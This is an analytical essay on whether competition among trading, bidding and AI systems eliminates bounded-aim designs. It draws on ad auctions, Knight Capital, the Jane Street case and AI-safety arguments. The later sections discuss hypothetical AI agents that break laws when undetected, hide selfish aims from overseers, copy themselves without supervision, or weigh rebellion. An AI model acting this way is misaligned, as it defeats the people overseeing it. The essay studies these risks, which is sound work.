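In this example, a bid 10% too high or too low loses 1% of the profit, a bid 20% off loses 4%, and a bid 50% off loses 25%. Overbidding loses as much as underbidding by the same percentage, so competition would favour accurate bids. Because small errors lose so little profit, competition would take a long time to separate a program with a 10% error from a perfect one.

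Prices in real auctions may cluster, in which case a small change in a bid can decide many auctions at once. Poor engineering can also cause larger losses. Aggarwal and colleagues describe research on software that uses separate systems for the budget and the return target. When the systems ran in sequence without coordination, they could perform badly and break the advertiser's limits. A little coordination was enough for them to perform about as well as the best combined system.

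A platform can test a new method by using it on a random part of its live traffic and keeping the old method on the rest. Both methods then have the same data, advertisers and access to auctions, so a difference in results comes from the method. A public contest can compare outside teams' methods in a similar way. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, held one called *Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Auctions* in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Later papers on bidding cite it, including *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026).

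Neither kind of test normally provides much evidence about the effect of aggressive goals, because the organizers set the same goal for every method. A platform could test this effect by having some campaigns stop after a fixed number of sales and letting others continue. Both groups could use the same data and software, so the effect of their goals would be easier to isolate than it is among trading firms.

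### Google's position in the auction

A bidder can also win because of its place in the auction system. The US government's antitrust case against Google concerned such advantages. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that Google had illegally tied its ad exchange, AdX, to DFP, the software publishers use to manage their ad space. Google also had policies that favoured its own business in auctions. First Look gave AdX a chance to buy a slot before other exchanges, and Last Look let it beat rivals' best price after they had bid.

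The shading example shows why Last Look was valuable. If the best rival bid is between 2 and 4 cents, a bidder that can see that bid pays just over 3 cents on average for a view worth 6. It earns almost 3 cents, compared with 2 for a bidder that knows only the range. An identical program that lacks this access and starts with the wrong estimate earns 1.5 cents on average, so it would have to double its profit to match the bidder with access. Changing how much weight the program gives to winning would not reveal the rival's bid.

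Size can reinforce this kind of advantage. A platform that handles more views can observe more results, make better predictions and attract more advertisers. The Department of Justice and its fellow plaintiffs argued in a filing on remedies that their proposals would correct "scale and data disadvantages" among Google's competitors. The filing is one side's argument and doesn't isolate how much of Google's success came from data, its auction rules or better products.

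Instead of a sale of AdX, the judge, Leonie Brinkema, ordered changes to Google's conduct, which Montoya describes:

- DFP must work with other exchanges as it does with AdX and share real-time data from both systems with competitors in the auctions.
- Publishers that use DFP no longer have to use AdX to reach the advertisers on AdWords, Google's most popular tool for buying ads.
- AdWords may not favour AdX and DFP when it places bids, unless an advertiser's instructions about returns require it.

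The rules last six years, although the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. The data-sharing requirements don't cover DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance, but this may be difficult. Government lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

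The Department of Justice has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. European regulators hold that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026).

If the remedy works, it will change access to auctions without changing any bidder's goals. Researchers could then see whether rival exchanges and bidding tools gain business, much as they saw what happened when storms on the Chicago–New Jersey route cost fast traders their lead. The remedy's effect would be harder to isolate than the storms' effect, because Google can adjust its software in response and AI may change online advertising over the same six years.

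### Comparing the effects

It would be convenient to rank these advantages by size, but the available figures measure different things:

| Difference | Associated result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software aims at clicks because it lacks purchase data | 31% higher cost per extra customer | Randomized experiment |
| Advertiser collects more data (among frequent updaters) | 67% more likely to be advertising eight months later | Correlation |
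| Advertiser updates campaigns more often (among those with more data) | 22% more likely to be advertising eight months later | Correlation |
| Software bids 20% too high or too low | 4% less profit | Calculation for one simple market |

How much a 31% rise in the cost per extra customer reduces profit depends on what each customer is worth to the advertiser. If a customer is worth $200, spending $1,000 at the median costs would yield a profit of about $4,240 with purchase data and $3,010 without it, a fall of 29%. If a customer is worth $60, profit would fall by 65%, from $572 to $202. At $45 a customer, a profit of $179 would become a loss of $99. Losing the data could therefore put some firms out of business while others remain profitable.

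These figures suggest that data can matter more than fine adjustments to bids. A large loss of data reduced profit by 29%, compared with 4% for a bid that is 20% off. However, a 20% error is moderate, and a very bad bidding program could easily do more damage than the loss of data. Comparing the effect of Google's access to auctions with these losses would require an estimate of what its tools would have earned under neutral rules.

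### eBay's useless ads

Competition can improve bidding only if bad bidding costs somebody money and the person in charge notices. For years, eBay paid search engines to show its ads to people who had just typed "eBay". In a 2012 experiment, it switched these ads off for several weeks. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that this had almost no effect on traffic, since eBay's free link was on the same page. The company then stopped buying such ads, which had cost it more than $50 million a year.

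The ads had looked excellent because they drew many clicks at a low price. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, cite estimates for ads of this kind when no competitor is advertising. In a simple comparison, the ad appears to add 40 visits per 100 searches, but experiments show that it adds about 1.4. If a click costs 10 cents, the advertiser pays $4 for 40 clicks and appears to get each visit for 10 cents, but each extra visit actually costs about $2.86.

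A program that maximized clicks would have bought many of these ads, and a better optimizer would have bought even more. eBay corrected the mistake by checking what the ads achieved, and this check did not depend on how strongly its software optimized for clicks.

The results appeared in March 2013 and received wide press coverage, so other firms could learn from them for free. Rao and Simonov examined five years of records from the search engine Bing. They compared 395 companies that, like eBay, rarely faced a competitor's ad when people searched for their names with a second group of 145 that usually did. The second group had a good reason to keep advertising, because a competitor in the top position can take about a fifth of the clicks.

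Companies in eBay's position cut these ads by about 11% relative to companies with competitors, mainly because some stopped running them altogether, though most carried on as before. The full effect took about a year to appear.

Rao and Simonov also found no increase in sudden changes in advertising of the kind that experiments produce. More than 70% of the 395 companies had at least one such change in their records over the five years, perhaps because a budget ran out. They could have used it to estimate what their ads achieved, but companies whose records implied almost no benefit later advertised just as much as those whose records implied a large one.

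One likely explanation is that the people who buy the ads aren't spending their own money. A marketing manager who tests whether the ads work may discover years of waste, which would help the company but could lose the manager part of the budget.

The losses were also small enough for most companies to survive. Even at eBay, the waste ended because its own staff ran an experiment, not because a better bidder drove the company out of business. A program that gives up 1 cent of a possible 9, as both programs with return targets did in the four-view example, could probably also last a long time unless its owner had almost no profit to spare.

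## Do markets remove algorithms that lack limits?

Trading firms have a stronger reason than advertisers to limit what their programs do, because a bad trading program can lose its owner's entire capital in a morning, while a bad bidding program usually wastes money a little at a time. The law also requires some limits, so it is hard to tell whether programs without limits are rare because they lose money or because they are illegal.

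### The usual limits

Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that a program that buys low and sells high isn't ready to trade until it also has limits on its risk and losses, people who monitor it and an off switch.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 makes some limits compulsory for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including when they lend that access to customers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule. The European Union's equivalent, a regulation called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and is more specific:

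| Limit | What it does | Required by US rule? | Required by EU rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure cap | Blocks orders that would put too much money at risk | Yes | Yes |
| Loss limit | Stops a program once it has lost a set amount | Not by name | Not by name |
| Price and size check | Rejects orders that are far too large or far from the market price | Yes | Yes |
| Message limit | Caps the number of messages a program sends | No, but brokers must check for duplicate orders | Yes |
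| Kill switch | Cancels all open orders at once | Not by name | Yes |

RTS 6 also requires the system to shut down a program after it has carried out its strategy a set number of times, and to keep it off until a designated person turns it back on.

Both sets of rules largely let each firm set its own numerical limits. According to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, a US broker chooses its own thresholds, tests its controls periodically and has its chief executive certify them each year.

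Firms also adopt limits that nobody requires, such as a maximum loss for each strategy. Hall says that trading firms share many of the regulators' worries because an erratic program also performs badly. In 2024, he understood that firms were using deep learning (large neural networks) to look for trading signals, but then building them into simpler, more predictable programs.

A limit that protects one firm can still harm the market. If many programs have similar loss limits, a fall in prices can make them all sell at once, which pushes prices down further.

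### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC's investigation established what happened:

1. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new service for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its order router could take part. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
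2. In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second person checked the work.
3. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.
4. At 9:30, orders with the marker reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The router's job was to split each customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had filled the whole order. But in 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares without retesting Power Peg, so the old code never registered that an order was complete and kept sending more.
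5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. When it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with the orders coming in, a simple check that would have exposed the fault. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so the account's holdings grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen and sent no automatic warnings.

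Within a week, a group of investors put $400 million into Knight and took control of most of the company. One of them was GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm, which merged with Knight in 2013. Virtu bought the combined firm in 2017. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5, which had been in force for a year when the router failed.

This was an engineering failure, and it provides little evidence about ambitious goals. Power Peg was designed to fill a customer's order and then stop, not to maximize profit, but it could no longer detect when the order was filled. A working profit maximizer would probably have done less damage, because continuing to make losing trades would have conflicted with its goal.

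The lack of a working exposure cap did ruin Knight very quickly once the accident began. But the unused code had been on Knight's servers for nine years, and the untested change for seven. In that time, Knight had grown into one of the largest traders in the country. Other firms may have been just as careless and never had an accident, so we can't tell from Knight's case how often carelessness ruins a firm.

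### When skipping a check pays

Checking an order takes time, and microseconds can decide which firm gets a trade. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, a practice called naked access. Competition had not eliminated it, and the SEC had to ban it with Rule 15c3-5.

Suppose a check slows a firm enough to cost it $10 million a year in lost races. Without the check, the firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $460 million, an average loss of $4.6 million a year. Skipping the check therefore gains the firm an average of $5.4 million a year. Of 100 firms that skip it, about 90 would get through ten years without an accident, and each would have earned $100 million more than a rival that kept the check. The check saves more than it costs only if the yearly chance of an accident is above about 2.2%.

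The firm's owners may tolerate even more risk, because they can't lose more than the firm has. If its capital is $200 million, lenders and trading partners bear the other $260 million of the loss, and the owners profit on average from skipping the check until the chance of an accident reaches 5%. This is one reason to require the check by law. FINRA's *Market Access* quotes the US rule's purpose as protecting a broker's own finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. Only the first of these is strongly in a firm's own interest.

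Requiring every firm to run the check also reduces the competitive disadvantage of running it, because an equal delay for all firms leaves the speed differences between them unchanged. Firms can still compete to build faster checks, but none can gain by having no check.

Markets can also reward excessive risk for years. Hall recalls the rise of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, in the mid-1990s. Banks and other funds hurried to hire mathematicians to trade in a similar way, and a senior trader told him, half-jokingly, "The more you do, the more you make". As the Kelly calculation would suggest, taking too much risk looked like skill until the losses came. The fund nearly collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

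An exposure cap therefore has some value to the firm that adopts it, even if the firm would choose a looser cap than a regulator would. A ban on market manipulation, by contrast, mostly protects other people. Hall imagines a program that learns to predict other traders' orders and learns that it earns most when markets are unstable, which would give it an incentive to make a shock worse. A loss limit would not discourage this, because the program would be making money. Hall notes that human traders already have the same incentive, and that regulators counter it with rules against market abuse.

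### Jane Street in India

In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, accused Jane Street of manipulating share indices. The case tests whether a very profitable strategy can amount to market manipulation. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the accusation in full. All its findings are provisional.

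Most of the case concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. An index option pays out according to the level of the index on the day it expires. On expiry days, the options market was enormous compared with the market for the stocks themselves. On 17 January 2024, it was 353 times as large by SEBI's measure, so a trader could move the index in a small market and profit in a much larger one. SEBI describes Jane Street's trading that day as follows:

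| Time | Bank stocks and their futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Built a position equivalent to 321 billion rupees that would gain if the index fell |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold nearly all of it | Profited as the index fell |

If the index fell by 1%, the firm would lose about 0.4 billion rupees on the stocks and gain about 3.2 billion on the options. It made 7.3 billion rupees on the options that day. Over 18 such days, it made 44.7 billion on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the stocks and futures.

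The two positions were probably too unequal for this to have been ordinary arbitrage between the stocks and the options. The two sides of an arbitrage should be about the same size, but the options position was more than seven times as large as the stock position. SEBI also argues that large purchases that the firm reversed within hours, usually at a loss, made no sense on their own.

Other parts of SEBI's evidence are weaker. To measure Jane Street's effect on prices, SEBI added up the differences between the price of each of the firm's trades and the price of the trade just before it. On this measure, the firm pushed up shares in ICICI Bank by 1,653 rupees in one morning, although a share cost less than 1,010 rupees throughout and ended the morning slightly lower. The total can be large even when the price doesn't change. If sellers keep accepting a bid of 100 rupees, and Jane Street buys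 at the ask of 101 after each sale, every purchase adds one rupee, so 1,000 purchases add 1,000 rupees. The measure shows that the firm's orders were aggressive in the traders' sense, but not how far they moved the market.

SEBI also picked nearly all of the 18 days from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. That is a reasonable way to look for manipulation, but it leaves out days when similar trading may have failed.

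Jane Street denies the charge. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank stocks had risen when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm also says two surveillance reports from late 2024, one by the exchange and one by a department of SEBI itself, found no evidence of manipulation. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports that the reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 12 of the 18 days.

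The tribunal has not yet decided whether Jane Street manipulated anything. The current dispute is over records the firm wants for its defence, including the identities of the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI considers these irrelevant because it hasn't alleged collusion. On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

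### What the case has cost

SEBI made Jane Street deposit 48.4 billion rupees, which Fortune (2025) put at $570 million. SEBI would return the money if it cleared the firm. Otherwise, the firm would forfeit its options profits from the days in question, with no deduction for its losses on the stocks.

Taking back profits is a weak deterrent if regulators miss some cases. Suppose a strategy earns $100 million and has a one-in-three chance of detection. If the firm only has to return the money when caught, it still earns about $67 million on average. Removing that average profit would take a total penalty of $300 million, including the returned money. India's securities regulator, SEBI, started its inquiry into Jane Street's trading in April 2024 after press reports about a lawsuit in which the firm accused former employees of taking a secret Indian trading strategy to a rival. SEBI might not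 have looked at the trading when it did if Jane Street hadn't sued.

The lost business has probably cost Jane Street more than the deposit. The firm made 365 billion rupees in India from January 2023 to March 2025, about 13.5 billion a month, so the deposit equals less than four months' profit. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI directions in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) confirms that the trading ban lapsed in July 2025, after the firm had paid. But Deccan Chronicle reports that it had still not resumed trading in India in October 2026. At the old rate, it would have made about 200 billion rupees in those fifteen months, four times the deposit. The true figure may be much lower, because SEBI had also tightened the rules on expiry-day options.

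None of this has come close to putting the firm out of business, and it had record revenue worldwide in 2025. Tower Research Capital, a US trading firm, also stayed in business after paying $67 million in 2019 for spoofing (placing orders it meant to cancel). *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) compares that case with Jane Street's. Penalties of this size can make a firm drop a strategy or leave a country, but they don't necessarily make it less ambitious elsewhere.

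If SEBI is right, the market rewarded the manipulation, and only regulators acted against it. The strategy may also have spread. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian entities of distorting futures prices to profit from options on smaller stocks (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). If Jane Street is right, its trading was lawful, and the case shows that trading near an unclear legal boundary can be costly. Kansal, a lawyer, thinks the order could blur the line between aggressive arbitrage and manipulation. If it does, cautious firms might avoid some legal strategies too.

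### A cap is not a stopping point

Nearly every trading program runs under limits, but this may not show that limited aims can survive competition, because a firm can cap a program's position and still want more profit. For example, a program that may never hold more than $1 million of stock might keep each position for ten seconds and earn a hundredth of a percent, or $100, each time. In a trading day of six and a half hours, it can do this 2,340 times and earn $234,000. The cap limits how much the program holds at once, but it sets no level of profit at which the program stops. A loss limit doesn't set one either, because it stops a program only when it is doing badly.

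A firm that wants more also has a reason to look for ways around its constraints. SEBI's order gives two possible examples. India bars foreign investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day, so an Indian subsidiary of Jane Street made those trades. SEBI says this got around the rule without breaking it. In February 2025, the exchange warned the firm to stop the suspicious pattern. SEBI alleges that the firm resumed it in May using only futures, which gave the impression of complying. People probably made these choices, not programs, but a firm that had already earned all it wanted would have had no reason to make them.

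The reply is that, whatever its owner wants, the program the firm runs has strict limits on its exposure and still competes successfully in this kind of trading. This is a good answer if the concern is how much damage a program can do. A program that can hold only $1 million of stock can't build up a $6 billion position, and the cap costs it almost nothing in races worth about £2 each.

But the program's owner sets the cap and can raise it. If the program does well at $1 million, a firm that wants more profit will try $2 million and keep raising the cap until the extra risk outweighs the extra earnings. The cap also works only while somebody maintains it, as Knight's disconnected $2 million limit shows.

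A daily profit limit, like the one in the proposed experiment with simulated traders, would be closer to a bounded aim. If real programs with such limits stayed in use for years, that would be evidence that bounded aims can survive. Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 requires a profit limit, and a firm that wants as much profit as possible has no reason to adopt one.

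## Does competition among algorithms show that bounded AI designs will be eliminated?

In the trading and advertising studies, bounded-aim programs did not compete against maximizers, so the claim that competition will eliminate bounded AI designs rests on more general arguments. These arguments differ on which trait competition would reward.

### More options

Hendrycks imagines companies that give AI agents a goal and limits such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies might weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker rule never does worse than one with the strict rule, because it can still obey the law whenever that pays best. Suppose the best legal plan earns $100 and the best illegal plan earns $130 after expected fines. The strict agent earns $100 and the loose one $130. If the illegal plan earned only $90, both would earn $100.

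The writer Gwern Branwen applies the same reasoning to autonomy in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives answers, such as a route suggested by a map program, and a person decides what to do with them. An agent AI acts on its own. It can always choose just to answer, so it can match any tool and do better whenever acting helps.

This reasoning depends on the agent choosing well among its options. A faulty program with more options can lose more money, as happened at Knight Capital. The reasoning also depends on others treating the agent the same way whatever its options are. Suppose a supplier offers credit worth $40, but only to agents that cannot break an agreement. The strict agent now earns $140, while the loose one still earns $130. Such trust matters little on an exchange, where traders rarely know who is on the other side, but it could matter a lot between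 businesses that deal with each other for years.

Neither argument is about how much an agent is designed to achieve. An agent with a bounded aim can have every option that a maximizer has, including the illegal ones, but it has no use for them once it has reached its target.

### Taking the human out

Gwern also makes an argument about delay, with high-frequency trading as the example. If a human overseer causes half of a trading system's delay, then no improvement in the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

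speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the human's share of the delay and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. With h at 0.5, software that is ten times faster makes the system 1.8 times faster, and infinitely fast software makes it twice as fast.

In real high-frequency trading, the human would cause much more than half of the delay. A person takes roughly 0.2 seconds to react, while the fastest firm in the Swedish data took about 10 microseconds in 2014. If a person had to approve each of that firm's orders, the person would cause about 99.995% of the delay.

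Human overseers can also add mistakes. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This is a good argument that competition selects for autonomy where reaction time decides who wins, and the trading evidence supports it. But it applies only when a person has to act between the signal and the order. Someone who sets a program's limits each morning and reviews its trades each evening does not slow it down.

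Autonomous programs can also have bounded aims. For example, an execution program can buy 10,000 shares without asking anyone. Most of Gwern's examples of what people want from AI also have a natural end, such as finding a particular photo or arriving at a destination. The exception is "a money pump spitting cash at us". Gwern expects the pressure towards autonomous agents to persist even where regulation or fear of disasters slows their adoption, but this prediction is about whether AIs or humans act, not about whether the AIs' goals are bounded.

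### Can good values compete?

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes work from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parent's concern for the children directs it. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. Human values might still compete, because AIs could work to promote them.

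The optimistic view is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, since they can copy any strategy that works for others. Someone who wants to maximize happiness could gather resources the same way as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and then use them differently.

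Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, and some stop to reflect while reckless rivals go ahead. The main worry in the talk is "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust-like agent would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even a paperclip maximizer would object, because it wants to make the galaxy into paperclips. Any agent that wants resources for some other purpose has to save some of them, so it could fall behind the locust-like agents.

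A bounded-aim agent seems to have a more obvious problem, because it can copy a maximizer's strategy until it reaches its target but has no reason to keep growing as the maximizer does. This is an inference from Carlsmith's argument, which mostly concerns agents that all keep competing for resources. Carlsmith also considers the very long run and stresses how abstract the discussion is.

In today's markets, a firm that consumes resources has to pay for them. Suppose a locust-like trading firm values speed for its own sake and pays $30 million a year for a connection that earns $20 million. It loses $10 million a year until its money runs out. If the connection earned $40 million, an ordinary profit maximizer would buy it too. A locust-like firm would therefore have an advantage mainly over firms that take money out of the business to spend on something else.

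The three authors' arguments have different consequences for bounded designs:

| What competition is said to favour | Who argues this | Could a bounded-aim system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak limits on means | Hendrycks | Yes |
| Autonomy | Gwern, Hendrycks | Yes |
| Growth for its own sake | Carlsmith | No |

Hendrycks comes closest to describing unlimited goals when he predicts that companies will give AIs vague, open-ended tasks. A company whose AI has made successful ads from detailed descriptions for a year might just tell it to produce a new campaign based on what worked before. Later, the company might give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire people. Such instructions leave the means almost entirely open, but an advertising campaign is still a task the AI can finish.

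### If ambition buys speed

Defenders of the elimination argument can reasonably reply that even if markets reward only speed, data and capital, an ambitious agent would try to acquire those things. Resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to collect them, a tendency AI researchers call instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal can never be fully met has reason to keep collecting. Selection for resources would then also select for ambition, as it does when aggressive aims lead firms to buy speed.

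Whether this happens depends on who decides to invest.

In trading today, human managers usually decide which programs get fast connections. They rent the server cabinets and pay for the microwave links, and they could give a bounded program the same connection as a maximizer. In advertising, software that bids for a new client can use a platform's data on its first day, even if its goal is limited. Selection can still favour ambitious owners in these markets, but that doesn't mean their programs need unlimited goals.

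An ambitious owner can even get unlimited profit-seeking out of bounded programs by starting them again whenever they finish. This costs time if a person has to approve each restart. Suppose approval takes five seconds:

| Time the program takes to reach its target | Share of time lost to restarts |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.8% |
| 5 seconds | 50% |
| 0.05 seconds | 99% |

Competition would therefore push owners to set larger targets or to automate the restarts. If a second program restarts the first one automatically, the two together have no stopping point, even though each run does. The EU's trading rules already make automatic restarts harder by requiring a person to turn a program back on after a set number of runs.

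The program's own aim matters much more if the program decides what to buy. Suppose a program earns $100 a day and could pay $30 a day for a faster connection that would raise its earnings to $160. A maximizer buys the connection because it would keep $130. A bounded program that needs only $80 a day doesn't. If rivals then get faster and its earnings fall to $60, the bounded program also has a reason to upgrade. But if installation takes three months, it will fall $20 short each day, or about $1,800 in total, and may not survive without savings.

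A designer could avoid this by giving the program a long-term goal, such as a 95% chance of earning $80 a day for the next five years. The program would then build up reserves and buy speed before it needed them. The goal would still be bounded, because a 95% chance would be enough to meet it.

The 95% is essential because a profit target doesn't bound the program's aim unless the required certainty is limited too. If the designer instead asks the program to make success as likely as possible, it can always find another safeguard. One might cut the chance of failure from 10% to 5% and the next from 5% to 2.5%, but the chance never reaches zero. Even a modest target of $80 a day would then give the program a reason to gather resources indefinitely.

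Hendrycks expects companies to hand more and more of these decisions to AIs because AIs will be cheaper and faster than managers. If he is right, the trading evidence will become less useful, since it comes from markets where people made most of the large investments.

### Breeding algorithms

People also decide which programs to copy. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI development more like breeding domestic animals than like natural selection. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, dogs are domesticated, but house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates.

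Breeders have made many dogs docile by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Competition among these dogs was fierce, but it favoured obedience because people chose the selection criterion. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even a fiercely competitive market need not produce selfish AIs. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AIs.

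The comparison with domestication fits trading programs well, since firms decide which ones to copy, change and delete. But firms select mostly for profit, so if programs with unlimited aims earned more, firms would have a strong reason to copy them. The comparison therefore answers the claim that competition is a blind force, but it doesn't show which programs profit-seeking firms will choose.

Boudry and Friederich also note that competition has sometimes made technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. But market competition rewards caution only under the right conditions. Airline passengers have a strong interest in avoiding crashes, and regulators punish unsafe airlines. But the victims of a manipulative trading program are usually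 other traders, who had no say in whether its owner ran it.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in two relevant ways. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its designers often don't understand how it works. They reply that breeders didn't understand genetics either, yet their selection wasn't blind. This is true, but a breeder can usually see whether a dog bites. A firm that looks at a program's profits may learn nothing about the program's aims, and a sophisticated AI could hide them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already need to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it wouldn't help an owner whose AI had become selfish in some other way.

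Boudry and Friederich's main concession is about AIs that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if such AIs competed for computing power and money over many generations. Bounded designs would do badly there. Suppose two programs each double their numbers every day, but one stops after ten days, when it has 1,024 copies. After twenty days, the other has more than a million copies, and the bounded program makes up about 0.1% of the total. The bounded copies might survive if the others leave them enough computing power.

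Even then, selection might not be blind, because very intelligent AIs could plan their own development. High-frequency trading offers no evidence about that situation, because even the fastest program in a market can't rent another server unless someone allows it.

### What aspiration-based designs give up

Some researchers are trying to build agents that don't maximize. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig and a colleague began, gives its agents target ranges, which *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* calls aspirations. An aspiration might be that a spaceship's expected position in a week is a particular point in space, with a standard deviation of at most 100 kilometres.

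The agent uses a model of the world to work out which results would still be possible after each action. It compares these with its aspiration, picks some actions that appear safe, and chooses among them partly at random. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several measures at once. An execution program could have one range for the number of shares, one for the price and one for the finishing time. It wouldn't combine these into a single score, so a very low price couldn't make up for buying too many shares.

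The most obvious cost is the profit that the agent doesn't pursue. Suppose a market-making agent has to earn an average of $1,000 a day. A cautious strategy averages $800 and a bold one averages $1,600. The agent can meet its aspiration by using the bold strategy on a quarter of days:

0.75 × $800 + 0.25 × $1,600 = $1,000

A maximizer would use the bold strategy every day and average $1,600, which is $600 more than this agent earns. A program that needed at least $1,000 could also do this and meet its goal, but this agent would miss its goal if it averaged $1,600.

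A larger cost may come from how developers would have to build such agents. SatisfIA assumes that people must write the decision method by hand so that it can't emerge from training. This rules out a single large neural network that learns to choose actions, although a separate network could still supply the model of the world. Language-model agents are not built in this modular way. A developer who switched might give up much of what has made recent AI successful, which could cost far more than $600 a day, though nobody knows how much. In spring 2024, about a dozen people were working on SatisfIA for a few hours a week and testing their agents in simple simulations.

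The project also acknowledges that an agent forbidden to maximize could get someone else to do it, for example by hiring a firm that runs a maximizer. A rule against causing others to maximize might close this loophole, but the project has left that problem for later.

A related design, the quantilizer, shows how much the cost of holding back depends on the market. It chooses at random from the best part of a list of possible actions, such as the top tenth. If 100 trading strategies earn $1, $2 and so on up to $100, the top ten earn $95.50 on average, so the quantilizer gives up only 4.5% of the maximum. But if the strategies are entries in a race that only the best one wins, it wins one time in ten and gives up 90%. Quantilizers would therefore suit an ad auction, where small errors in a bid cost little, much better than a race for an outdated offer. (A quantilizer doesn't have a bounded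 aim in the strict sense, because it still ranks actions by how much they achieve. It limits optimization strength.)

### Cautious and satiable AIs

A newer proposal keeps the neural networks and changes what they learn to want. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, according to the formula:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much it values that wealth. The value rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, and a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. These preferences are meant to make the AI safer, because even if it had bad goals, it would rather accept a small, reliable wage than attempt a risky rebellion.

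These AIs don't quite have bounded aims, since another dollar always adds some value, but the added value soon becomes tiny. At $800, an AI already has 99.97% of the value it could ever get.

One might expect such a cautious AI to be a hopeless trader. Forethought replies that the AI is cautious only about its own money. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious about their own wealth too, and funds design bonuses that make them take more risk with the fund's. For an AI with the formula above, a firm could use this scale:

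| Firm's profit | AI's payment | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| $500,000 | $60 | 0.45 |
| $1 million | $230 | 0.90 |

The value of the payments to the AI rises in proportion to the firm's profit, so the AI is indifferent between a certain $500,000 for the firm and a 50% chance of $1 million, just as a firm that maximizes expected profit would be. The payments cost the firm almost nothing.

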